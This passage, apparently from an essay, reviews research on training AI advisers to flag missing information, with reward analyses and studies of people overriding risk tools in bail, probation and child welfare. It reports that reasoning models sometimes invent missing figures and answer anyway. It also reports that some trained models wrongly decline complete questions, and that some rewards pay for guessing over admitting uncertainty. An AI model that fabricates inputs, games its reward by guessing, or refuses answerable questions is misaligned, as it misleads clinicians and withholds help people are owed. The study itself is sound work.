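The paper gives two detection rates for Qwen3 after plain training. The rate in the text is 77.8%, which would leave a gap of 14 percentage points between noticing and abstaining. The rate in the results table is 69.4%, which would leave a gap of 6 points. The lower rate is probably right, because it fits the paper's finding that the model abstained 91.7% of the time after noticing.

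Gu and colleagues' method, *Judge-Then-Solve*, makes the model judge whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it. The model lists the given information and what it has to find, checks whether anything necessary is missing, and writes "answerable" or "unanswerable". If it writes "unanswerable", it must stop reasoning and explain what is missing. In one example, Jenny gives a third of a pizza to Bill and a quarter to Mark, then eats two slices herself, and the question is how many slices remain. The model stops because the question doesn't give the number of slices in the whole pizza.

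The model was trained first on 1,091 examples of this format and then with reinforcement learning. A response earned points for following the format, for giving a final answer that matched the model's verdict on whether the question could be answered, and for reaching the right outcome. A small adjustment favoured shorter responses when the model had wrongly answered an incomplete question.

After this training, both models abstained in more than 99% of the cases where they had noticed a gap. The format makes noticing and abstaining almost the same act, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. The Qwen3 model noticed no more gaps than it did with a simple instruction in the prompt. It still missed 27% of them, which a rule about what to do after noticing a gap can't fix.

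After training, the DeepSeek model also wrongly declined to answer 7.6% of complete questions and the Qwen3 model 5.3%, though both had answered every one before.

### What the reward teaches

The reward for the right outcome, which Gu and colleagues used in both kinds of training, is simple enough to analyse:

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question is complete | +1 | 0 | −1 |
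| Information is missing | 0 (no answer counts as correct) | 0 | +1 |

Let p be the chance that information is missing, given everything the model has read, and let a be the model's accuracy on complete questions. Then the average rewards are

abstaining: p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

answering: a(1 − p)

Abstaining pays when 2p − 1 is greater than a(1 − p), which rearranges to

p > (1 + a)/(2 + a)

When a is 0.9, the threshold is 1.9/2.9, or about 0.66. If a model's estimated chance that something essential is missing is 60%, it will earn more on average by answering (0.36 points) than by flagging (0.20). The points for format and consistency don't change this, since a model can earn them either way.

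The threshold causes no trouble with the pizza question, because a careful reader can be almost certain that a number is missing. It does cause trouble with a rare exception. Suppose a developer labels the 50 patients on blood thinners as cases with missing information and the other 950 as complete. For each patient, p is 0.05, so answering earns 0.86 on average and abstaining loses 0.90. A model that learns this reward perfectly will answer every time, and it would do the same if half the patients took the drugs.

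The reward also preserves some of the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues criticise. When a complete question is too hard for the model, it loses a point for answering "I don't know" but not for guessing wrong.

A developer could lower the threshold by deducting k points when the model answers despite missing information. The threshold becomes (1 + a)/(2 + a + k), so lowering it to 5% requires a penalty of about 35 points. But the model would then abstain on all thousand patients once p rose slightly above 5%, falsely flagging about 950 of them.

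Rewarding the model for asking a question works better. If the model loses q points for asking and the reply reveals the missing fact, asking raises its expected score whenever the probability of an exception, p, is greater than q. With a penalty of 0.02, a 5% chance of an exception is enough to justify asking.

*Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) uses a reward that is higher for asking for the missing premise or giving a conditional answer than for simply refusing to answer. A conditional answer suits the ethics case well: "If she has told someone in private that this is her own decision, respect it."

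### Training on a single problem

Models that already detect many gaps may need very little training to act on them. In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) trained Qwen3 models on one arithmetic problem, calculating the cost of a 36-minute payphone call. The rate drops to 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but the problem doesn't give the earlier rate.

The method needs no answer key. It uses two copies of the same model, one of which also has a short instruction to answer if the question is answerable and abstain if it isn't. That copy never changes. Each training step works as follows:

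1. The copy without the instruction writes 32 responses to the payphone problem.
2. At every point in those responses, the copy with the instruction gives its own probabilities for the next word.
3. Training moves the first copy's probabilities towards the second's, by reducing the average KL divergence between them.

After ten steps, the model behaves much as if it always had the instruction. Li and Gu tested it on 744 questions in mathematics, history and science. They counted a success when the model answered an answerable question correctly or abstained on an unanswerable one.

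| Qwen3-4B | Unanswerable questions | Answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 47.0% | 90.6% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 74.8% | 90.3% |
| Trained on 1,120 mixed problems | 76.7% | 90.0% |
| Trained on the payphone problem | 86.1% | 87.1% |
| Trained on the payphone problem with the rate restored | 45.8% | 90.3% |

The last row is the most informative because the two payphone problems are identical except that one omits the sentence giving the first rate, and only training on that one increased abstention. So the improvement did not come from practice at arithmetic or from the wording of the problem. Training on five short templates about incomplete decisions, with no numbers, also worked fairly well.

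The comparison with 1,120 problems is less striking than it looks, because the larger run used each problem only once and the answerable problems, about two fifths of the total, taught the model little. A run on 672 unanswerable problems reached 83.4%. The payphone problem may also have been a lucky choice, since four other problems that worked produced slightly lower overall scores.

Li and Gu give evidence that the training changed how the model acted on missing information, not whether it recognised it. A simple classifier could tell from the model's internal activity whether a question was answerable about equally well before training (area under the curve 0.957) and after it (0.955). But the share of cases in which the model noted missing information in its reasoning and then answered anyway fell from 42.7% to 4.5%.

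If the same rates applied to the thousand patients, the model would flag 43 of the 50 who take blood thinners. It abstained on 3.2% of answerable questions, so it would raise only about 30 false flags. The method's failures show why it is unlikely to work this well.

When Li and Gu trained on two problems where the instruction barely changed the model's predictions, abstention hardly improved. These were intricate puzzles, and even the copy with the instruction tended not to label them unanswerable. The method can only train the model to flag what it already detects when prompted, and Li and Gu acknowledge that it can't fix errors where neither copy detects any uncertainty.

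### Rewarding a model for stopping

Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) took a related approach in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*. They first gave people some of the same questions as the models. The 83 participants they analysed spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, and abstained more reliably than any of the reasoning models.

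On unanswerable questions, the models typically mentioned the missing information within about the first quarter of their reasoning, then kept reasoning. Some made up a plausible number for the missing quantity and calculated with it. People who failed to abstain tended to make a different mistake, such as assuming that a question about who the prime minister is referred to their own country.

The researchers therefore rewarded models for stopping soon after they noticed the gap:

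reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if the response is right, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (n − k)/n

Here n is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and k is the number of the first sentence that mentions missing information. A model that first mentions missing information in sentence 10 and abstains after sentence 40 earns 0.63. If it stops at sentence 12 instead, it earns 0.92.

Across four small models, the new reward increased abstention on unanswerable questions by an average of 17.5 percentage points (the abstract gives 14.7%) and made reasoning 44% shorter. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points, compared with 9 when the researchers simply penalised length. Rewarding only the right response also increased abstention and reduced accuracy by only 2 points, so the main benefit of the new reward may be speed. That speed is useful for an adviser in a busy emergency department, but the reward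 still depends on the model mentioning the missing information.

### Visible and invisible gaps

In most of these datasets, the missing piece leaves a hole that a careful reader can find. The cost of the payphone call in dollars is

16r + 20 × 0.20

where r is the rate for the first 16 minutes. Without r there is no answer, and anyone who tries to do the calculation will find that out.

Nothing similar happens with the ethics form or the Glasgow-Blatchford score. The gap is invisible because neither calculation ever needed the missing fact.

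Researchers make training data in ways that favour visible gaps. Kirichenko and colleagues created some of their unanswerable questions by deleting everything before the final question. *Pause or Fabricate?* (2026) describes a more selective procedure. A program splits a problem into sentences and deletes one that contains a digit and isn't a question. A language model then judges whether the problem is still solvable. If it isn't, the deleted sentence counts as essential, and otherwise as redundant.

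In a full account of the woman's case, the program would never choose the sentence "Her son told her that the family could not cope" because it has no digit. Even if it did, the model would probably judge that the rest of the account still supported an answer, and the program would label the son's pressure redundant. A model trained on that label would learn not to flag such pressure when an account leaves it out, which is the opposite of what the hospital wants.

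Visible gaps may also be easier to solve without training. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), models received reference material that covered only some parts of a question. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the uncovered parts. Adding one sentence that told it to stay within the material reduced that to zero. The same instruction cut the rate for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B from 90% to 6%, but the model also began to withhold answers on 7% of the parts the material covered.

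But an instruction to stay within the material would not help with the ethics form, and might do harm. The form fully supports the advice it gives, so the model can find the problem only by thinking of something the form doesn't mention.

### When usable material fills the gap

The most relevant evidence comes from *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026), which tested whether models notice missing information less often when they have something to calculate with. Madiraju added one of two made-up statements to arithmetic questions that each lacked a necessary fact. In one example, the question asks for a total in dollars but gives no price. If the added statement is that Jones was born in Ohio, the model replies that the problem has no financial information. If the statement is that Jones sells each item for $3, the model multiplies $3 by 14 and answers $42.

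The original problem supports neither statement. Yet all four models flagged the gap less often when the statement was usable, by 8 to 30 percentage points. The flagging rate fell from 85% to 55% for the smallest model and from 91% to 79% for the largest.

The models may have been right to accept the price. When someone says "given that Jones sells each for $3", it is normal to take that as part of the question, and nobody had told the models to reject such statements. The price was also invented, whereas the entries on an ethics form are true. Still, models seem to check for missing information mainly when they can't proceed without it, and a completed form always lets them proceed.

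Madiraju also told the smallest model to label each question "answer", "ask" or "reject" before responding. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 61% to 39%, and it became worse at rejecting contradictory questions. Judge-Then-Solve has a similar first step, but its models lost only 4 or 5 points of accuracy, though they were tested on different questions. Small models, at least, may need training to do this kind of check, not just a prompt.

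*Load-Bearing Context* (Majmudar and Filatova, 2026) used 53 puzzles from a linguistics competition, in which solvers work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from translated examples. In 46 of the puzzles, at least one example contained a word that was needed to answer a question and appeared in no other example. The researchers deleted such an example and left the rest of the puzzle intact. They told three leading models to abstain if they lacked information, but the models rarely abstained.

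This is weak evidence that the models failed to notice the missing information, because they often gave the right answer anyway. They may have remembered the published puzzle, or worked out the word from similar ones.

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested the more recent models Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message in conversations from HealthBench, then collected the models' replies. In a sample of 50 replies, a panel of AI judges found 24% too confident, given what was missing. Two independent clinicians and Afrasyab, who is a physician, judged by majority that 46% were too confident.

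Most of the gaps were obvious even in these conversations, because 24 of the 33 shortened messages behind the sample stopped in the middle of a word. Another problem was that 14 of the 33 could still be answered.

The difference between the judges and the clinicians also matters for training. Gu et al. and Tsvilodub et al. both used AI judges to decide which responses to reward. If a judge accepts medical replies that don't adequately acknowledge their limits, training will produce more of them.

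### Training data for the harder case

What follows is a proposal, and none of the studies above has tested it. The training data would consist of sets of cases with identical forms but different background notes. One set might look like this:

| Nurse's note | Right response |
|---|---|
| Her son visited on Monday and talked about the garden. | Respect the refusal |
| Her son visited on Tuesday and talked about the garden. | Respect the refusal |
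| Her son visited on Monday and told her that the family could not cope and she should refuse. | Flag the case and recommend a private conversation |
| Her son said the same, but she later told a nurse in private that she had decided against such operations years ago. | Respect the refusal |

The second note changes a detail that shouldn't matter. The fourth contains the same pressure as the third but adds a fact that makes the flag unnecessary. Without these two notes, a model could score well by flagging every case where a relative visits or says something about coping.

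Training on the form alone would not be enough, for the same reason that more cases of refusals made under pressure would not help METHAD. So in half the training cases, the model could read the note along with the form. In the other half, a simulated nurse would have the note and reveal its contents only if the model asked a relevant question. Since the form is the same every time, the model would have to learn to ask before it knew whether anything was wrong. A small penalty for each question would discourage it from asking about everything.

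Ethicists would decide the right response, and each would see only one version from a set, as in the moral-relevance test. If they split evenly, the developer should leave the set out or train the model to report the disagreement.

The proportion of exceptions in the training data also matters. About 60% of the training questions in Tsvilodub and colleagues' study were unanswerable, and the pool that Li and Gu used had a similar share. A model trained on such a mixture may learn to predict exceptions far more often than they occur in a hospital. Most of the sets should therefore contain no exceptions, only ordinary notes about visits, meals and sleep.

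The notes could also easily contain accidental clues. If those that describe pressure are always longer, or always contain a quotation, the model can learn to detect length or quotations instead of pressure. The same person should write all four versions in the same style and at roughly the same length.

A moderate collection seems affordable. Twenty forms with ten kinds of missing fact and four versions of each would give 800 cases, fewer than the 1,091 examples that Gu and colleagues used to teach their format. If three ethicists judged each case and took five minutes over it, the work would take 200 hours. (The ordinary sets would add to this, but they need less discussion.)

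It is much less certain that a model trained on ten kinds of missing fact would notice an eleventh. Abstention did spread from a payphone problem to history and science, but in all those subjects the model could already recognise that something was missing. The image classifier that learned "other" from cups and skyscrapers also recognised bottles and cans as "other", but failed on hamsters. Developers should keep some kinds of missing fact out of the training data entirely, then test whether the model notices them.

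Before paying for training, a developer could run an inexpensive check based on the work of Li and Gu, who found that they could identify useless training problems in advance by measuring how much an instruction to abstain changed the model's predictions. A hospital could test the model on a few dozen ethics forms, with and without an instruction to list what could change the advice and compare that list with the form. If the instruction makes a clear difference, the model already has some of the knowledge it needs, and a little training may be enough to make it use that knowledge without the instruction. If the instruction makes almost no difference, the training examples will have to come from people or from a stronger model.

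## Wording the flag and deciding who acts on it

A correct flag can still do harm, because the person who receives it may overrule advice that was right or follow wrong advice despite the flag. Flags are useful only if the people who act on them make better decisions than they would by simply following the tool's advice.

Suppose a hospital's adviser raises 100 flags, and 20 of them concern real exceptions (all these figures are invented). Staff change the advice for 16 of the 20, correctly, and for 8 of the other 80, wrongly. The hospital gains eight right decisions. If staff wrongly changed the advice for 24 of the 80, it would lose eight. When both kinds of mistake are equally bad, flags help if

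π × s > (1 − π) × t

where π is the share of flags that concern real exceptions, s is the share of those exceptions that staff correct, and t is the share of false flags on which they abandon good advice. Research on people who can overrule formulas suggests that t is often too high.

### Clinicians who saw the formula's answer

Psychologists have compared clinicians with formulas since before Meehl's 1954 book on the subject. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes a later preface in which Meehl cites a review of 136 such studies, no more than 5% of which favoured the clinicians. But someone who receives a flag usually knows the formula's answer and can depart from it, instead of competing with the formula.

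Dawes, Faust and Meehl described two studies of that situation in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989). One used the Goldberg Rule, which adds and subtracts a few scores from a personality questionnaire to classify psychiatric patients as psychotic or neurotic. Judges who received the rule's result for each patient and could depart from it generally improved a little, but every one of them would have done better by always following the rule.

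In the other study, Leli and Filskov asked clinicians to diagnose progressive brain dysfunction from test results. A statistical rule was right 83% of the time. Without the rule, inexperienced clinicians were right 63% of the time and experienced ones 58%. When they saw the rule's result, their accuracy rose to 68% and 75%, respectively, but both groups lost part of the benefit by departing from the rule too often.

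In both studies the clinicians worked from the same test results as the rule, so they had no outside fact that could justify departing from it. The studies show that people see exceptions where there are none, but not how well people do when they know something the rule leaves out.

### Probation officers

Probation officers know such things because they meet the people they assess. The Level of Service tools, which score the risk of reoffending, let officers override the final risk level. *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) summarises several Canadian studies of these overrides.

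| People assessed | Number | Share overridden | Direction | Prediction after overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults convicted of sex crimes | 1,905 | 35.1% | Mostly up | Worse |
| Adults convicted of other crimes | 24,245 | 15.1% | Mostly up | Worse |
| Young people with sex offences | 204 | 74% | All up | Worse |
| Young people with other offences | 184 | 41.6% | All up | Worse |
| Adults on probation or released from custody | 3,646 | 6.5% | 144 down, 93 up | Worse among those overridden |

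The officers in the last row lowered more risk levels than they raised and still made predictions less accurate, which suggests that excessive caution is not the whole problem. However, in a study of 11,008 young people in Ohio that used a different tool, officers overrode 7% of the results and the fall in accuracy was not statistically significant.

Cohen and colleagues' study covers 259,571 people under US federal supervision. Officers score each person on 15 predictors in the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), and the total puts the person at one of four risk levels. An officer who thinks the level is wrong can override it with a supervisor's approval. Officers did this for 27,480 people (10.6%), and the published percentages imply that they lowered the level for only about 250 of them.

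For the people whose level changed, the table shows how many police arrested again within two years.

| Risk level | Rearrested, by original level | Rearrested, by level after override |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 7.0% | 9.7% |
| Low/moderate | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Moderate | 27.9% | 16.9% |
| High | 18.2% (33 people) | 16.9% |

The original levels separated these people fairly well, with an area under the curve of 0.67, but after the overrides it fell to 0.56. Some of that fall occurred because officers moved 93% of the people with sex-offence overrides to the highest level, and a scale that gives nearly everyone the same value can't rank them. Overrides for an individual reason, which officers had to justify in full, lowered the figure less, from 0.67 to 0.63.

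Closer supervision may have prevented some arrests and made accurate overrides look mistaken. Cohen and colleagues reject this because the overall rearrest rate was 15.0% under both sets of levels, but the two rates had to match because both sets describe the same people. An earlier study they cite is more useful. It found that, among 58,524 people assessed with the PCRA, those with overrides were rearrested about as often as others at the same original level. Either the officers' reasons carried little information about risk, or closer supervision happened to cancel the extra risk almost exactly.

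Substance abuse was the most common reason for individual overrides, given for 25.1% of them, and another 9.6% cited criminal history. The PCRA already scores both, so officers who raised the risk level for either reason may have been counting the same fact twice.

### Bail judges at the same release rate

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023; published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025) is the most careful study of overrides. It examined 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. An algorithm scored the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode the recommendation in 18% of cases.

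A direct comparison of misconduct rates would be unfair to lenient judges, who release riskier people on purpose. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

1. Take a judge who releases, say, 80% of defendants, and find the share of them who commit misconduct.
2. Find the score cut-off at which the algorithm would also release 80%.
3. Estimate the misconduct rate among all defendants below that cut-off.
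4. Subtract the second rate from the first.

If a judge ranks defendants in the same order as the algorithm and differs from it only by preferring to release more people, the difference is zero. A positive difference means the judge chose the wrong people to release.

The third step is difficult because nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done. The researchers relied on the court assigning judges almost at random among cases from the same shift, so all the judges see similar defendants. Some judges release nearly everyone below a given cut-off. The researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against their release rate, then extended the line to a release rate of 100% to estimate the misconduct rate for the whole group.

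On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. The result doesn't depend much on how far the researchers extrapolated. When they extrapolated only to the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The estimate that 69% of judges did worse than releasing people at random is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points.

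Angelova and colleagues then compared the judges who had at least a 90% probability of being worse than the algorithm with all the other judges, a larger group than the best 10%. Both groups overrode the algorithm equally often and treated its inputs in much the same way, but they differed in how they used facts that the algorithm lacked.

In a survey, the better judges reported giving more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less to demographic facts, mainly race. Only 28 judges answered, and each difference is about twice its standard error, so the survey is suggestive at most.

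The court records are more informative, because some reports the judges read already contained something like a flag. In about 10% of cases, a pretrial officer had noted an aggravating factor outside the algorithm, such as a threat to a victim. These factors predicted misconduct, yet the weaker judges were more likely than the better ones to release defendants who had them. The weaker judges were also less willing to release people with no telephone number or an address in another state, though these details did little to predict misconduct.

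Earlier cases also affected weaker judges' later decisions. After these judges held a hearing for someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' rate hardly changed.

### Child-welfare screeners and a software fault

The evidence from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is more favourable to human discretion. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 they began to see a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records. A software fault then caused some database queries to return zeros, so the screen sometimes showed the wrong score.

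De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with those workers had seen. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and around 30% of the others. Their suspicions were usually sound, since the county went on to provide services in more than half of the underestimated cases they sent for investigation, but in only 15% of the others they sent.

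A later analysis by the same researchers, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), found that workers also reduced racial disparities compared with the tool alone. If the county had investigated the calls with the highest displayed scores, it would have investigated 66% of calls involving Black children and 51% of other calls. The workers investigated 62% and 53%, respectively.

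But the fault did not affect calls at random. Calls with understated scores may have been more worrying in ways that a worker could hear on the phone. The tool also attached a mandatory flag to the highest-risk calls, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to close them. The flag appeared by mistake in 41 cases, and workers seemed to investigate more of these than they should have, though there were too few to be sure.

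The tool misread facts that were among its variables, and the correct values were still in the county's records. Workers could open those records, and many had learned to screen calls before the tool existed. The bail judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, and they typically asked the defendant nothing. The two settings differ in many other ways, but people probably use outside facts better when they can check them.

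### When prediction is the wrong test

All of these studies judge people by how well they predicted something. That is reasonable for bail, because the law in that city allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Angelova and colleagues note that judges sentencing defendants and colleges admitting students may have several aims at once, which makes the effect of discretion harder to measure. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that in Allegheny County, too, risk is only one factor in deciding whether to investigate.

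A moral exception can be right even when the prediction is sound. Suppose staff speak privately with the woman who has refused the operation on her leg and find that the decision is her own. She then dies, as the form predicted. Staff were right to have the conversation, even though a study that scored interventions by survival would show no benefit from it. Such a study would also show no benefit from the London doctors' decision to keep five low-risk patients in hospital for social reasons.

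This objection does not help the probation officers much. Federal policy lets them override the PCRA when they think it misstates the risk of reoffending, so it is fair to check whether they were right about that risk. (The sex-offence overrides are a partial exception. The study counted any new arrest, and officers may have been more worried about how serious a new offence would be than about how likely it was.)

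A moral purpose doesn't make anyone's judgement more reliable either. A doctor who had a bad experience with a domineering son last week may suspect that this week's patient is being pressured, much as some judges reacted to a violent crime by a stranger. The evidence on prediction is therefore a reason to be careful with moral overrides, even if it can't show how often they are wrong.

A flag should at least identify the kind of exception. For example, "His risk may be higher than the score suggests" calls for a medical check, while "The prognosis stands, but the refusal may not be her own" calls for a conversation.

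### What to put in a flag

A useful flag has five parts, which the table fills in for a bleeding man with a Glasgow-Blatchford score of 0.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| The omitted fact | He takes warfarin every day, and the score has no entry for it |
| Its source | His daughter's message, which nobody has confirmed |
| The direction in which it pushes | His risk may be higher than the score suggests, by an unknown amount |
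| What the tool would have advised | Send him home |
| Who can check | The pharmacist, from his prescriptions, or the ward, with a blood test |

If the flag names the fact, software can check that fact against the tool's list of inputs and drop the flag if the tool already counts it, which helps to avoid the PCRA officers' mistake. The flag should also leave out facts that are merely unusual, because the weaker bail judges gave weight to missing telephone numbers and neglected the warnings that mattered.

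Knowing the source lets a doctor judge how far to trust the fact. A nurse's report of hearing the son tell his mother to refuse is much better evidence than a language model's guess from the length of his visit. Models also misread notes, and a doctor who can see which line the model relied on will catch such a mistake quickly.

If a flag doesn't indicate the direction of the effect, people will assume one. Federal probation officers nearly always moved people to higher risk levels, and a doctor who reads only that a case is "unusual" will probably admit the patient. The flag should not include the size of the effect unless somebody has estimated it, since liver patients with exceptions often received far too many extra points.

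Some facts don't push towards the opposite answer at all. The son's pressure on his mother is a reason to wait, not to operate.

Stating what the tool would have advised shows whether the fact makes a difference. It also keeps the original advice on record, just as the liver registry kept each patient's laboratory score.

The last part of the flag should name a person or a test so that the reader can easily check the warning. The Allegheny workers could do a similar check by opening the records behind a doubtful score.

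A confidence percentage does not belong on the list, because it would look like evidence about the missing fact without being any.

### Two flags for the pressed refusal

Suppose that the nurse's note mentions only the son's late visit, and that nobody has asked the woman in private why she is refusing. A good flag might read:

> The form's advice is to respect this patient's refusal. That is right only if the decision is her own, and the form has no entry for pressure from relatives. The night nurse recorded a long visit from her son yesterday evening but not what he said, and nobody has asked her in private why she is refusing. If he pressed her, staff should not act on her refusal yet, but the pressure would not justify operating without her consent. A doctor or nurse should speak to her alone this morning.

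A bad one might read:

> This case may involve complex family dynamics and ethical considerations outside this tool's scope. The tool's confidence is 62%. Please use clinical judgement.

Staff can't act on the second flag, even though nothing in it is false. It would fit almost any patient with a family, so staff would soon learn to ignore it. It also leaves the doctor to guess which relative is meant, what that person may have done, and whether the worry is that the patient will have the operation or that she won't.

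Overstating the evidence is the opposite fault, and a more dangerous one. A flag that read "The son has coerced the patient, so disregard her refusal" would be specific and easy to act on, but the nurse's note does not support it. A late visit justifies only a private conversation. Staff who acted on the flag could accuse an innocent man and override a decision the patient made freely.

### Choosing who acts

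The person who checks the fact need not be the one who decides. A pharmacist can confirm the warfarin, but a doctor should decide what to do about it. In the other case, a nurse the woman trusts may learn more than a consultant would. If the woman describes what her son said and staff still disagree about whether it was pressure or honest advice, they can take the case to an ethics consultant.

Nobody with a stake in the answer should do either job. This rules out the son, but professionals can have a stake too, as the transplant programmes did when they wrote exception letters for their own patients.

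Past performance is a better guide than seniority to who decides best. Neither years of experience nor a law degree predicted which bail judges did well, although former police officers were less likely to be among the better ones. Judges' performance in the earlier half of their cases had a correlation of 0.64 with their performance in the later half, after allowing for chance. Following the idea behind learning to defer, a hospital that kept records could send factual flags to the staff who had handled them best, but it would have no comparable record for moral flags.

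Requiring a second person to approve an override is not much of a safeguard. Federal policy required a supervisor to approve every PCRA override, and predictions were still less accurate after overrides. A supervisor who reads the same file and the officer's reason for the override will probably agree with the officer.

It would be better to require a check of the supposed fact before anyone reconsiders the advice. In the worse version of the example with 100 flags, staff corrected 16 real exceptions but abandoned good advice in 24 of the 80 other cases. If a check had shown that the supposed fact was untrue in 60 of those 80 cases, and staff had followed the tool in all 60, they would have made about 6 such mistakes instead of 24, turning a net loss of eight right decisions into a net gain of about ten. But a check helps only when the supposed fact is untrue. A blood test can confirm that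 a man takes warfarin, but not whether that is reason enough to keep him in hospital.

The hospital also has to decide how easy a flag should be to dismiss. In Allegheny County, where workers needed approval to close a call with a mandatory flag, Fogliato and colleagues found that investigations of the highest-risk calls rose from 65% to 77% after the county adopted the tool. The 41 mistaken flags suggest that such a rule also makes people follow flags that are wrong. Requiring approval may be a good rule if following a false flag takes ten minutes of private conversation, but not if it takes up a hospital bed that somebody else needs.

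### Showing or withholding the tool's answer

The adviser can show its usual answer beside the flag or withhold it until someone has checked the fact. The main argument for withholding it is that recommendations influence people. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. The results fit the idea that a recommendation changes how much blame people risk for their decisions. For instance, a doctor who sends a patient home despite a flag has some protection from blame if the screen also showed "discharge".

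Extreme scores may be especially hard to ignore, and the man on warfarin has the lowest score possible. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and finds that they disregarded mid-range scores but paid attention to extreme ones.

However, people generally decide better with a good formula's answer than without it, as the clinicians in Leli and Filskov's study did. When a flag is false, withholding the formula's answer deprives them of the right one.

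None of these studies gave people the same flag with and without the tool's answer, so the size of the trade-off is unknown. Suppose staff who see the answer correct 60% of real exceptions and wrongly abandon the advice on 5% of false flags, while staff who don't see it correct 80% of real exceptions but make the wrong decision on 20% of false flags.

| Real exceptions per 100 flags (invented figures) | Right decisions, answer shown | Right decisions, answer withheld |
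|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88 | 80 |
| 60 | 74 | 80 |

With these numbers, withholding the answer is better when more than about 43% of flags concern real exceptions. If missing an exception is four times as bad as wrongly abandoning the advice, the threshold falls to about 16%. A hospital whose flags are mostly false should therefore show the answer, unless a missed exception would be very serious.

A compromise is to ask staff for their own view before showing them the tool's answer. Fogliato and colleagues describe the evidence on this approach as mixed, so a hospital should test it before relying on it.

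The adviser can also separate the forecast from the recommendation. When the omission is factual, the forecast itself is in doubt, and the adviser can show it with the omission noted, such as "Score 0, not counting warfarin." If experts already know that the number is misleading for a certain group, as cardiovascular risk calculators are for people with type 1 diabetes, the adviser should not show a number.

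When the adviser's variables leave out a moral consideration, its forecast is still sound and staff need it. They should know that the woman will probably die without the operation, because that determines how soon someone has to talk to her. Only the recommendation to respect her refusal is in doubt. The adviser can make that recommendation conditional on what she says in private, so that nobody reads it as permission to stop asking her.

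## Measuring whether the flags are right

How a hospital should handle flags depends on how many of them are right, and the hospital can't tell that from the flags alone. It needs test cases where someone already knows whether an omitted variable changes the advice. A developer can make these cases by deleting a variable from a working tool or by writing pairs of cases that differ in one fact.

### Deleting a variable that matters

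Heart failure adds two points to the Glasgow-Blatchford score, so a hospital that discharges patients with 0 or 1 will admit a man whose only marker is heart failure. If a developer takes heart failure off the form, the man scores 0 and goes home. His is a case the AI should flag, and the full score gives the right answer, which is to admit him. A woman with heart failure whose score drops from 10 to 8 stays in hospital either way, so a flag on her case would be a false positive.

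The test has four steps:

1. Choose a variable that changes the advice in a fair number of past cases.
2. Rebuild the tool without it, using the same data. The remaining variables will take over part of its effect, as haemoglobin does for blood thinners.
3. Run both versions on fresh cases and list those where the advice differs.
4. Give the flagging system the shorter form and the patient's notes, and count its flags on the listed cases and on the rest.

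The shorter form should show no sign of the deletion. *AbsenceBench* (2025), which tests whether models notice that text is missing, found that they did much better when a placeholder marked the gap. A form that jumps from question 4 to question 6 would help in a similar way. A language model may also name heart failure because the published score was in its training data, so the developer should repeat the test with an unpublished tool.

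In the closest published example, *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), Huang, Zhang and colleagues took decision trees from clinical guidelines and textbooks and withheld the last few findings on the path to a diagnosis or treatment. The model could ask for one finding at a time before it answered. They built logic puzzles in a similar way. Models judged only 0.6% of the incomplete puzzles to be complete, but when two facts were missing, no model picked the right pair more than 40% of the time. A test that counted flags without checking which facts they named would have scored these models as nearly perfect.

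Lucky guesses can also distort the results. Huang and colleagues report that one mid-sized model got 60% to 70% of MediQ's medical cases right from the opening facts alone. They therefore record separately whether the model's answer is right and whether the facts it has collected settle the answer. They also run each problem with every possible hidden answer, so that always guessing the most likely one fails.

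A developer should also check that the system can handle the case when no facts are missing. *QuestBench* (2025) contains problems with exactly one missing fact, and models had trouble choosing the right question to ask even when they could solve the complete version.

None of these studies rebuilt a working tool, and their problems all have visible gaps, so the hospital's test is probably harder.

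### Writing matched pairs

Deletion works only for facts that a form once recorded, and no form recorded pressure from a relative. The developer has to write the cases for such facts. For example, the woman with the infected leg might speak little English, while the form again records only her capacity, prognosis and stated wishes.

| Nurse's note | Right response |
|---|---|
| A hospital interpreter translated while her son waited outside. | Respect the refusal |
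| Her son translated while a hospital interpreter waited outside. | Flag the case and ask her again through the interpreter |
| A hospital interpreter translated while her son waited downstairs. | Respect the refusal |

It matters who translated, because a son who wants her to refuse may not relay what she says, but where he waited is irrelevant. The two notes that end in "outside" contain exactly the same words, so a system can't pass the test by reacting to the word "son".

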